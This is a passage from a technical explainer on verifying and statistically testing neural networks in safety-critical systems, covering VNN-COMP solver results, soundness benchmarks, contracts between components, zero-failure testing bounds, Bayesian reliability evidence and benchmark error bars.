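The two *x*₂ terms cancel, and the claim follows without any split, though the bound only just meets the claimed limit. To prove *y* ≤ 0.25, the solver would still have to split. The most successful current solvers combine such linear bounds with branch-and-bound and run many branches in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs).

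### From ACAS Xu to today's competition

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks, and applied it to an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 networks with 300 hidden units each. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The researchers wrote ten properties for these networks. One is that a network's advice must not be "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

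Reluplex took between seconds and days for each property, and some runs never finished. Solvers have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three solvers settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, so a quarter of the claims about these much-studied networks were false. An aviation engineer would still have to judge which counterexamples could endanger an aircraft.

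VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. Its organisers run all the solvers on rented computers of equal cost. In 2026 the main track contained 3,373 claims about 467 networks, grouped into benchmarks of related claims. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the claims, or 94%. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit per claim | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
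|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
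| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers trained to be provable | Not stated | 6 minutes on average | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The overall figure of 94% makes verification look easier than it is, because almost a third of the claims come from the safeNLP benchmark, whose networks are tiny. α,β-CROWN settled 91% of the remaining claims. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple solver that one of the organisers entered as a baseline, settled 46% of all claims with an attack followed by bound propagation and no branching.

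The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The winner settled every claim about VGGNet16 but only 62% of those about vision transformers, which have about 2,000 times fewer parameters. Some of the VGGNet16 claims are easier because they allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers use the same basic design as language models, with operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and their benchmark leaves out claims that a simple method could prove. VGGNet16's 138 million parameters are still few compared with the many billions in current language models.

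Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark of classifiers trained to be provable, measured their performance on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With a radius of 2/255, one network classified 84% of test images correctly, and the solver could prove robustness for 66%. With a radius of 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design fell to 57% and 35%. A carmaker would be unlikely to accept a detector with such low accuracy, even if about a third of its answers came with a proof.

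### Solvers that make mistakes

Solvers contain bugs of their own. The organisers of VNN-COMP give a solver 10 points for a correct result and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. They count a result as incorrect if the verdict is wrong, or if the solver reports a violation without a valid counterexample. In 2026, eight of the 13 solvers had at least one incorrect result on the main track. Agate had 955, which its developer blamed partly on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and the winner had one.

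Vibecheck, which came second, had no recorded errors. Stanley Bak, one of the competition's organisers, and Doug Wehbe built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. This result is encouraging, but the organisers' checks can miss errors because nobody knows the right answer to most of the claims in advance. When two solvers disagree, the organisers run the counterexample through the network, and if it is valid, the solver that claimed a proof is wrong. If no solver finds a counterexample, a false proof receives full points.

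The vision transformer benchmark shows how much this matters. The solver ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 claims, while the winner reported proofs for 123. ACT may have been right, but the benchmark's designers had removed most claims with a known counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound solvers, which can "prove" false claims. No solver found a counterexample to any of the 200 claims, so a program that printed "proved" every time would have earned the same perfect score as ACT.

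Some benchmarks address this problem by including claims whose truth the designers already know. Edoardo Manino built one from logical formulas with true-or-false variables. He generated 50 formulas that are true for some values of their variables and 50 that are never true. He then encoded each formula as a small network whose output reaches a given value only if the formula can be true. SuperSimple returned 14 incorrect results on these 100 networks, and CORA, a solver from the Technical University of Munich, returned one.

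A network made from a formula doesn't much resemble a trained classifier. *SoundnessBench* (2024) instead describes how to plant known faults in trained networks. Its developers train a network to get certain chosen inputs wrong but to be correct and robust almost everywhere else. Ordinary attacks tend to miss these planted counterexamples, so the solver has to attempt a proof. If it reports a successful proof, it is unsound. The developers planted 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. The 2026 competition included a newer set of 60 claims, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team itself. The winner's only incorrect result on the main track was on this set, where NeuralSAT had eight.

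These benchmarks supply the known faults needed to answer the second of the four laboratory questions. But they measure a solver's error rate only on the kinds of claims they contain, and a developer who fixes the errors they reveal may leave others in place. A more general solution is for the solver to write out its proof step by step, so that a much simpler program can check it. Researchers have built solvers that do this, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

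Users also need to know whether a solver's result is a proof. SobolBox, another entrant, searches for the most extreme outputs by sampling and reports that a claim holds if no output it finds violates the claim. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". For larger networks, NNV, from Vanderbilt University, offers a method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

### Arithmetic on the real computer

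Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. For example, most programming languages evaluate 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004. In the worked example, the linear bound came to exactly 0.3, so a rounding error in the solver could make a valid proof fail. With other numbers, an error in the opposite direction could make an invalid proof succeed. A solver can prevent the second problem by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down.

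Not every solver protects against rounding errors on all hardware. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers of the French solver PyRAT claimed that its results stay sound despite rounding, and they entered it on a computer without a GPU. A year later, they made this claim only for ordinary processors and entered PyRAT on a computer with a GPU, which allowed it to handle larger networks.

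Rounding also makes it harder to tell a valid counterexample from an invalid one. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one solver could prove a claim, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input has had to lie exactly within the permitted set. If the output comes within 0.0001 of violating the claim but doesn't violate it, the solver that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the organisers don't count the result against a solver that claimed a proof. They run every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. This makes the verdicts repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline input may still produce a different result on another implementation.

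A proof about the original network doesn't automatically cover the rounded version that runs on board an aircraft or a car. The proved property can still hold for the rounded version if the original network satisfies it with some margin. In the worked example, the original output never exceeds 0.2, so a rounded version whose output differs by at most 0.05 still satisfies *y* ≤ 0.3. Without a reliable limit on the difference, engineers have to verify the rounded network itself.

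### "Is a pedestrian" has no formula

The main objection to formal verification, which even perfect solvers would not resolve, is that a proof covers only the sets *X* and *Y* that someone has written down. Nobody can write a formula over pixel values for "is a pedestrian". If such a formula existed, programmers could use it directly instead of training a detector.

Local robustness needs no formula for the correct output because it starts from an image that a person has already labelled. The proof therefore covers only images that differ slightly from labelled ones. It doesn't cover a street that nobody photographed, and it depends on the label being right. It also doesn't show that the network is accurate, since a classifier that answers "pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust.

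The changes these proofs allow also differ from most changes in real camera images. Snow or dusk alters an image by far more than 8 brightness levels per pixel value. A VNN-COMP benchmark called MetaRoom uses a more realistic change, the movement of a camera in a room, but its claims cover movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than a robot's camera moves in ordinary use.

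Researchers have tried to describe more natural sets of images with a second network that generates them. In one benchmark, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A generator produces these images from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in its surroundings. The solver treats the generator and the steering network as one network with four inputs. It can prove claims about every image the generator can produce, but only observation can show whether real taxiways look like those images.

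Proofs about language classifiers have the same gap. To build safeNLP, researchers collected sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and rephrased each in several ways. A language model turned every version into a list of numbers, and the researchers drew a box around the versions of each sentence. The solver checks whether a small classifier assigns every point in the box to the same class. The proof does not cover the language model, so a new rephrasing may fall outside the box. A counterexample inside the box may also not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

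### Verifying the controller

One reply is to leave perception aside and verify the part of the system that decides what to do. The inputs of a controller are often quantities such as distance and speed, for which engineers can write formulas. This is why ACAS Xu has been such a successful example. A carmaker could similarly require that a learned braking controller brake fully whenever

*d* ≤ *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*),

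where *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the car's speed, *t* the delay before braking and *a* the deceleration. A solver could check this for every combination of distance and speed in the operational design domain, instead of for the surroundings of a few recorded cases.

VNN-COMP contains several tasks of this kind. Seven solvers settled all 62 claims about networks from Collins Aerospace that predict how long an aircraft part will last. Two solvers settled all 80 claims about whether a controller brings a small drone back to a steady state after a disturbance. However, to make the drone's motion easier to analyse, the benchmark replaces the equations of flight with a small network trained to approximate them. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and someone has to show separately that it is close enough to the real drone.

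Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue for concentrating proof on parts like these. They consider it unrealistic to prove the correctness of a whole foundation model (a large general-purpose model, such as a language model), because these models are too big, behave partly at random and accept open-ended inputs. They also point out that many dangers arise between components, so a proof about the model alone would not cover them.

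### Contracts between components

Engineers can connect the separate parts with contracts. A contract specifies what a component assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. If each component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumptions, engineers can derive a property of the whole system in some cases.

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, which presents a tool for combining such evidence, give the example of a car that brakes automatically behind another car. They divide it into three components with these contracts:

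- The perception system estimates the distance to the car in front to within a stated error.
- The control system brakes fully if the estimate is below a danger threshold, which depends on speed.
- The brakes, when fully applied, slow the car by a stated amount.

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road and needs 16 metres to stop, as in the earlier pedestrian example. If the distance estimate can be wrong by 2 metres, a stationary car 16 metres ahead may appear to be 18 metres away, so the threshold must be at least 18 metres. On a wet road the stopping distance is 23 metres, so the threshold must be at least 25 metres. If the contract for the brakes relies on an unstated assumption that the road is dry, the car could crash on a wet road even if the proof contains no errors.

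Engineers can support each contract in a different way. The control system's contract doesn't depend on the outside world, so they may be able to prove it outright. They can measure the braking force on a test track. Perception is the difficult part, but Vin and colleagues can prove something about it too. Their car has a radar, a laser sensor and a camera with a learned model, and uses the median of the three distances. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer does so if the air is free of rain and snow. When both guarantees hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median must be accurate whatever the camera's model returns. For example, if the radar reads 29.5 metres, the laser 30.4 and the camera 80, the median is 30.4.

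This proof about a system with a learned component requires no knowledge of how the component works. But it relies on the manufacturers' guarantees being true, and it stops applying in bad weather. In snow, only the radar's guarantee remains, and if the laser and the camera are both wrong in the same direction, the median is too. Engineers then have to test the perception system in the conditions where it is least reliable.

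A contract can also leave out the most important failure. A guarantee that the distance is accurate to within 2 metres is of no use if the system misses the obstacle and reports no distance. Zheng and colleagues therefore want contracts to cover more than the form of the output. In their example, a component that reports a pedestrian should also provide its evidence, where and for how long the report is valid, how uncertain it is, and under which operating conditions it is reliable. When those conditions don't hold, the component should report "unknown". This would let the controller slow down when the camera is blinded by the sun, but it wouldn't help when the detector gives a wrong result with high confidence.

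### Verifying only a fallback

Engineers can restrict proof even further, to a simple controller that takes over in an emergency. In this design, called a Simplex architecture, a capable but unverified controller normally drives the car while a monitor checks whether safety conditions hold. If they don't, the monitor switches to a fallback controller whose only task might be to brake. The fallback can be small enough to verify, and the developer can retrain the main controller without repeating that proof.

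However, the monitor has to detect the danger in time. Zheng and colleagues note that some properties depend on things nobody can observe while the system is running, and that a monitor is only valid if its inputs represent the world correctly. If the monitor and the main controller rely on the same camera and the same detector, both will fail to detect the same child, and the verified brakes will never engage. A separate radar makes this less likely, but the carmaker still needs to know how often both sensors fail together. No solver can calculate this from the network's parameters, so the carmaker has to estimate it from observations.

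## How much testing statistics demands

Suppose the carmaker wants to show that its radar and camera both miss a pedestrian in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. It stages encounters on a test track, and at least one sensor detects the pedestrian every time. A short calculation gives the number of successes it needs to make this claim.

### Trials without a failure

Let *p* be the failure probability that the carmaker wants to rule out, here 0.0001. A system that fails with exactly this probability passes one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A worse system is even less likely to pass them all. The carmaker chooses a small probability α, often 5%, of letting such a system through, and runs enough trials that

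(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ α.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.0001 and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is 29,955.8, so the carmaker needs 29,956 trials without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in 10,000. The 95% means that a system that violates the requirement would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this particular system meets the requirement, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

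For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, and ln 0.05 is approximately −3. Reaching 95% confidence therefore requires about 3/*p* trials, and 99% confidence requires about 4.6/*p*.

One failure makes the test considerably longer. If *m* = *np* is the expected number of failures, the probability of seeing at most one failure is close to e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*). This falls to 5% when *m* is about 4.74, so the carmaker needs 4.74/*p* trials, or about 47,400. Before it starts testing, it also has to decide how many failures to allow. If it plans for none, sees one and then extends the test to 47,400 trials, a system that just misses the requirement gets two chances to pass, and the risk of accepting it rises from 5% to 7.6%.

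A system ten times better than required can also fail the test, because it still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 29,956 trials. It would fail the longer test, which allows one failure, only 8% of the time.

### One failure in a billion hours

For civil transport aircraft, the most often quoted requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. This figure formally excluded software faults. The target isn't extravagant. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that an aircraft has many critical systems. By the 3/*p* rule, showing that a system meets the target takes 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one system, or 342 years for 1,000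 copies running day and night.

In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the most promising ways around this number in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They first considered reliability growth models, which use the record of failures during debugging to predict how reliable a program will be after further fixes. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.7 times longer. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first,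 so the remaining ones are harder to find and fixing each one improves reliability less.

Another option is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But somebody has to establish that they fail independently, and joint failures are as rare as the failures that made testing infeasible. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing would most likely reveal nothing. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that an input that is difficult for one version tends to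 be difficult for the others.

If a carmaker's two sensors each miss one pedestrian in 100, multiplying the rates gives one joint miss in 10,000. This calculation assumes that the sensors' misses are independent. If a person behind a parked van is hard for both to detect, the true rate could be much closer to one in 100.

Testing faster than real time helps with systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. For a flight control system, which receives about ten inputs per second, the same calculation gives more than a million years.

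Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot quantify reliability at these levels, so engineers must either accept a weaker requirement or give up measuring reliability. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method existed for validating such requirements in systems that rely on complex software, even when engineers combine tests with other evidence. Both papers concern software in general and predate the use of large neural networks in cars. Eighteen years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still considered the basic message valid but objected to being cited for a fixed limit such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing is feasible.

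### Miles without a death

Road vehicles have a less extreme target. In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

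The required mileage depends on the outcome measured, the precision and the confidence level. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than only show that it is below a limit, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet matches human drivers. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components, which would reduce the 275 million miles to 64 million.

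They concluded that developers cannot establish safety before release by test-driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries. Crash rates measured on public roads can draw on many more miles, but only once the cars are in use.

### Assumptions behind the bound

The formula rests on four assumptions, all open to doubt for learned systems: the trials are independent, they resemble actual use, the system stays the same, and the testers recognise failures.

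A camera recording 30 images per second produces 29,956 images in less than 17 minutes. Those images are weak evidence that a detector fails less than once in 10,000 images, because neighbouring images are nearly identical. Survey statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, 300 video clips of 100 images each provide about as much information as 600 independent images, which support a limit of only one failure in 200. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, represent such dependence with a second unknown, the probability that a test fails when the previous one did.

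Test conditions also have to occur in the same proportions as in use. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in snow and none elsewhere, and that snow makes up 5% of driving but only 0.1% of the test. Of 30,000 tested pedestrians, 30 are in snow, and the detector has a 74% chance of finding them all. In use it would miss one person in 2,000, five times the limit the test seemed to establish. Testers can include extra snow and correct for it with weights, a technique called importance sampling, but they need to know how common snow is in use. For conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody could use test results from one environment to predict reliability in another. Trained networks make this harder because their failures can depend on image features that nobody thought to record.

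Each change to the system restarts the count, because a test result applies only to the version tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also notes. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would drive about 22 million miles a year, but with a new version each month, each version would get only 1.8 million. If no one died in those miles, they would show with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below 164 per 100 million miles, or 150 times the human rate. A developer may believe that each version is at least as good as the last, but the road test cannot confirm it. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix can do, which is also true of retraining.

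The fourth assumption concerns the test oracle. If annotators overlook one in five of the pedestrians that the detector also misses, the carmaker needs 25% more trials. If they always overlook the same half-hidden people as the detector, no number of trials will reveal the fault. Annotators can also make the detector appear to fail when it was right. One such error per 1,000 labels would produce about 30 apparent failures in 30,000 trials, and somebody would have to investigate each one. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that confidence in the results now depended more on whether the oracle and the test equipment were trustworthy.

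### Using the same test set again

The bound also applies to only one system, which the developer has to choose before the test. If a team tests 20 detectors that each have a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, each has a 5% chance of a clean result. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A team that knows it will try 20 can compensate by dividing α by 20, which raises the requirement from 3/*p* to 6/*p* trials. Machine-learning teams rarely know the number in advance, because they look at the score, change the model and test again. Over many rounds, the design can start to fit the peculiarities of one test set.

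Researchers had reason to suspect that this had happened to the best-known image collections. Developers had used CIFAR-10 for years to select models when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for it, following the original procedure as closely as they could (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018). The accuracy of a broad range of models dropped by 4% to 10% on the new set. Accuracy also dropped when Recht and others repeated the experiment with ImageNet, a larger collection (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

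The results don't match the suspicion that developers had fitted their models to the old test images. The models kept almost exactly the same order on the new images, and each percentage point gained on the old test set came with more than a point on the new one. If the suspicion were right, the newest models should have gained least on the new images, because they had been through the most rounds of selection. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models couldn't handle the difference.

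This is reassuring for people who use benchmarks to rank models, but not for anyone who needs the score itself to be right. For a classifier with 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the usual 95% error bar is ±0.5 percentage points. The smallest drop in accuracy was several times larger than that, even though the researchers had tried to reproduce the same kind of images. A safety engineer should therefore worry about reusing test sets, but probably more about whether the test images match those the system will receive in operation.

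### Starting from other evidence

If testing alone takes too long, a developer can try to use what it already knows as additional evidence. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which states how probable each failure rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. Few people can justify a complete prior, so *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) proposes conservative Bayesian inference for self-driving cars. An assessor then needs to defend only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the death rate is at most ε". The calculation uses the prior that fits this statement but gives the least support to the safety claim.

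For a claim that the rate is below *p*, the worst case puts 90% of the probability at exactly ε and the other 10% just above *p*. The odds in favour of the claim are 9 to 1 before the test. After *n* miles without a death, they are about 9e^(*n*(*p* − ε)) to 1. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the car needs

*n* = ln(19/9) / (*p* − ε) miles.

If ε is a tenth of the human death rate, the assessor needs about 76 million miles instead of 275 million. The reduction comes entirely from the prior. An assessor who starts only 50% sure needs 300 million miles, slightly more than in the classical calculation, while one who starts 95% sure needs none.

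The evidence for the prior therefore has to be very good, as the 2019 paper acknowledges. A developer might cite its record as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that, starting from ignorance, ten successful products out of ten justify a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that the next will succeed. That seems high enough, provided the developer knows that all ten met the target, which testing could not show. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method with new theorems and further conditions for applying it to self-driving cars, but the method still needs evidence for the prior.

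A claim about a shorter future period is easier to support. Under Littlewood and Strigini's model of an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing has a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running for a further time *t* without failing. After a million miles without a failure, the chance of another million is only 50%, but the chance of another 100,000 is 91%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a policy by Bishop and colleagues that uses a similar idea with conservative priors. The developer deploys in stages, limits the risk at first, and makes claims about only a finite period ahead. Safe operation gradually strengthens those claims. This is a reasonable way to introduce a car, though the first stage still exposes people to a system that nobody has yet shown to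 be safe enough for the final stage.

### A separate estimate for each situation

A single failure rate also does not show where the failures occur. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dusk, and keeps a separate estimate for each. A developer can collect the data in shadow mode, in which the component processes real input but does not influence the vehicle.

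The estimate for each situation starts from a prior worth two observations, one success and one failure. After *r* successes and *s* failures, the expected success rate is (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2), and the measure of uncertainty is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). In a simulation of eight situations with known failure rates, the estimates converged on the true values. Herd and colleagues then trained a standard object detector on a public collection of road images and counted how many of the labelled people it found.

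| Situation | People labelled | People found | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% |

The overall figure is badly wrong for fog, although it looks precise because it rests on 24,650 people. When Herd and colleagues combined the estimates for the separate situations into one, the expected success rate stayed the same but the measure of uncertainty was 21 times larger, about what one would get from observing 1,150 people.

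Twenty-two people is a small sample, but it is enough to suggest a real weakness. A conventional 95% interval for 5 successes out of 22 runs from about 8% to 45%, well below the overall rate of 65%, and the estimate stayed between 22% and 28% when the prior was changed. However, the interval assumes independent observations, and several of the 22 people may have appeared in the same image. Herd and colleagues also moved some clear-day results into the foggy category to imitate a system that misjudges the weather. Moving even a small share of them made the detector look visibly better in fog than it was.

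CUBICS helps a carmaker decide where to test next or which conditions to exclude, but it doesn't reduce the amount of testing. The carmaker would still need 29,956 trials in each of eight situations to show that the failure rate in each is below one in 10,000. The method also assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation. Finer divisions make this assumption more plausible but leave fewer observations in each situation.

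### Testing the assumptions of a proof

A proof about the controller can also reduce what the tests have to establish. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that engineers know the control program and the vehicle's motion exactly, but not how often the vehicle position estimated from the camera is wrong.

Engineers first record runs in one environment and calculate a range for the probability of each perception error. For example, the camera might place the vehicle one metre too far left between 2% and 5% of the time. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes the lowest probability of a safe run that any error rates within those ranges could produce. The engineers then collect data in a new environment and use Bayesian inference to calculate the probability that the error rates there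 fall within the original ranges.

The result is a nested guarantee, in which an engineer might be 90% confident that the model holds in the new environment and, if it does, that at least 95% of runs are safe. Wider ranges raise confidence in the model but lower the guaranteed share of safe runs. If the new environment differs too much, confidence in the model drops, so the guarantee weakens instead of continuing to rely on a false assumption.

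This approach can reduce the data needed because engineers measure perception errors at every step of a run instead of waiting for rare crashes. Peper and colleagues demonstrated it on two simple tasks, a synthetic one in which a vehicle follows waypoints and a standard one in which a simulated car climbs a hill. The validation step reliably distinguished familiar environments from altered ones. On a real road, however, errors often persist, as when fog obscures a camera's view for a whole journey. Because the model samples the environment's influence independently at each moment, the calculated chance of an accident could be much too low.

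### Two error bars for one score

Tests of language models usually consist of a fixed list of questions, and developers report the share that the model answers correctly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST report AI 800-3) shows that this share can represent either benchmark accuracy, which is the model's performance on exactly those questions, or generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider population of similar questions from which they might have come.

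Suppose a language model takes a 200-question test. It always answers 150 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly. It answers the other 20 correctly half the time, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Its expected score is 80% in either sense, but the 95% error bars differ.

| | Each question asked once | Each question asked ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ± 2.2 points | ± 0.7 points |
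| Generalized accuracy | ± 5.5 points | ± 5.1 points |

Repeating the questions averages out the model's randomness, which is the only source of uncertainty about its accuracy on these 200 questions. For the wider population of questions, the main uncertainty comes from which ones were chosen, and asking the same ones again hardly reduces it. Evaluators often divide the standard deviation of the results by √*n*. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains that this gives a valid error bar for generalized accuracy but is too wide for benchmark accuracy. One model can therefore be significantly better than another on the benchmark without being significantly better on such questions in general.

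Keller and colleagues also recommend a method called a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the probability *P* of a correct answer satisfies

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question.

A model with ability 1 answers a question of difficulty 0 correctly 73% of the time, and one of difficulty 2 only 27% of the time. The evaluator estimates all abilities and difficulties together, treating the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. In an evaluation of 22 language models on three benchmarks, this method gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower error bars. It requires more assumptions, although evaluators can check some of them.

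The method also distinguishes consistent mistakes from erratic ones. A set of models scored about 83% on two tasks, one on reading small tables and one on judging whether arguments are valid. The models were more consistent when asked the same table question again than when asked the same argument question again, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. This matters for safety because taking the majority of a model's repeated answers can correct erratic mistakes but not consistent ones.

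Neither error bar accounts for differences between the benchmark's questions and those that users ask. The one for generalized accuracy is valid only if the questions resemble a random sample from the population of interest, and few benchmark designers draw them that way. Even with a perfect sample, a model that answers all 200 questions on a safety test correctly may, by the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence, still fail on up to 1.5% of such questions. At a million similar requests a day, that would be up to 15,000 failures.

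## Experiments that check whether test methods find faults

The calculations in the previous section assume that the tests can reveal the failures that matter. For many methods of testing neural networks, the only support for this assumption is an argument that tests of a certain kind ought to find faults. Researchers can check such a method by trying it on networks whose faults they already know, just as a laboratory checks a method for measuring lead on samples with a known lead content.

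### Detections and false alarms

Researchers apply the test method to some systems with known faults and some sound ones, and count how many of each it flags. Suppose they train 20 pedestrian detectors with a planted fault and 20 without one. If the method flags 15 of the faulty detectors and 3 of the sound ones, its detection rate is 75% and its false-alarm rate is 15%.

A carmaker needs to know the probability that a flagged detector is faulty, which also depends on how common faults are. Suppose one detector in ten is faulty. Among 1,000 detectors, the method flags 75 of the 100 faulty ones and 135 of the 900 sound ones. Only 75 of the 210 flagged detectors, or 36%, are faulty, so a flag is mainly a reason to investigate further. Of the 790 that pass, 25 are faulty, so a pass lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to about 3%.

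With twenty detectors in each group, the rates are only rough estimates. The 95% intervals are 51% to 91% for detection and 3% to 38% for false alarms. The share of flagged detectors that are faulty would be 13% at the unfavourable ends of both intervals and 76% at the favourable ends.

The rates also apply only to the kind of fault the researchers planted. In *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) list several things that people call faults in neural networks: adversarial examples, other inputs that a network gets wrong, coding mistakes, and badly chosen training settings. They note that research on coverage measures, the best-known family of test methods, has relied mainly on adversarial examples.

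### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage, which the ECSS handbook includes, began as a substitute for code coverage. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that in most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed counting neurons instead. For a set of test inputs *T* and a threshold *t*,

neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds *t* for at least one input in *T*) / (number of neurons in the network).

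Neuron coverage is based on the idea that each neuron responds to some feature, such as a wheel or a nose, so a test set that leaves many neurons inactive would leave part of what the network learned untested.

Full coverage can be easy to reach. The two-unit network in the section on proof has the hidden units ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). The single input *x*₁ = 0.6, *x*₂ = 0.5 makes both units positive, so it covers both at a threshold of zero. But three of the four combinations of active and inactive units remain untested.

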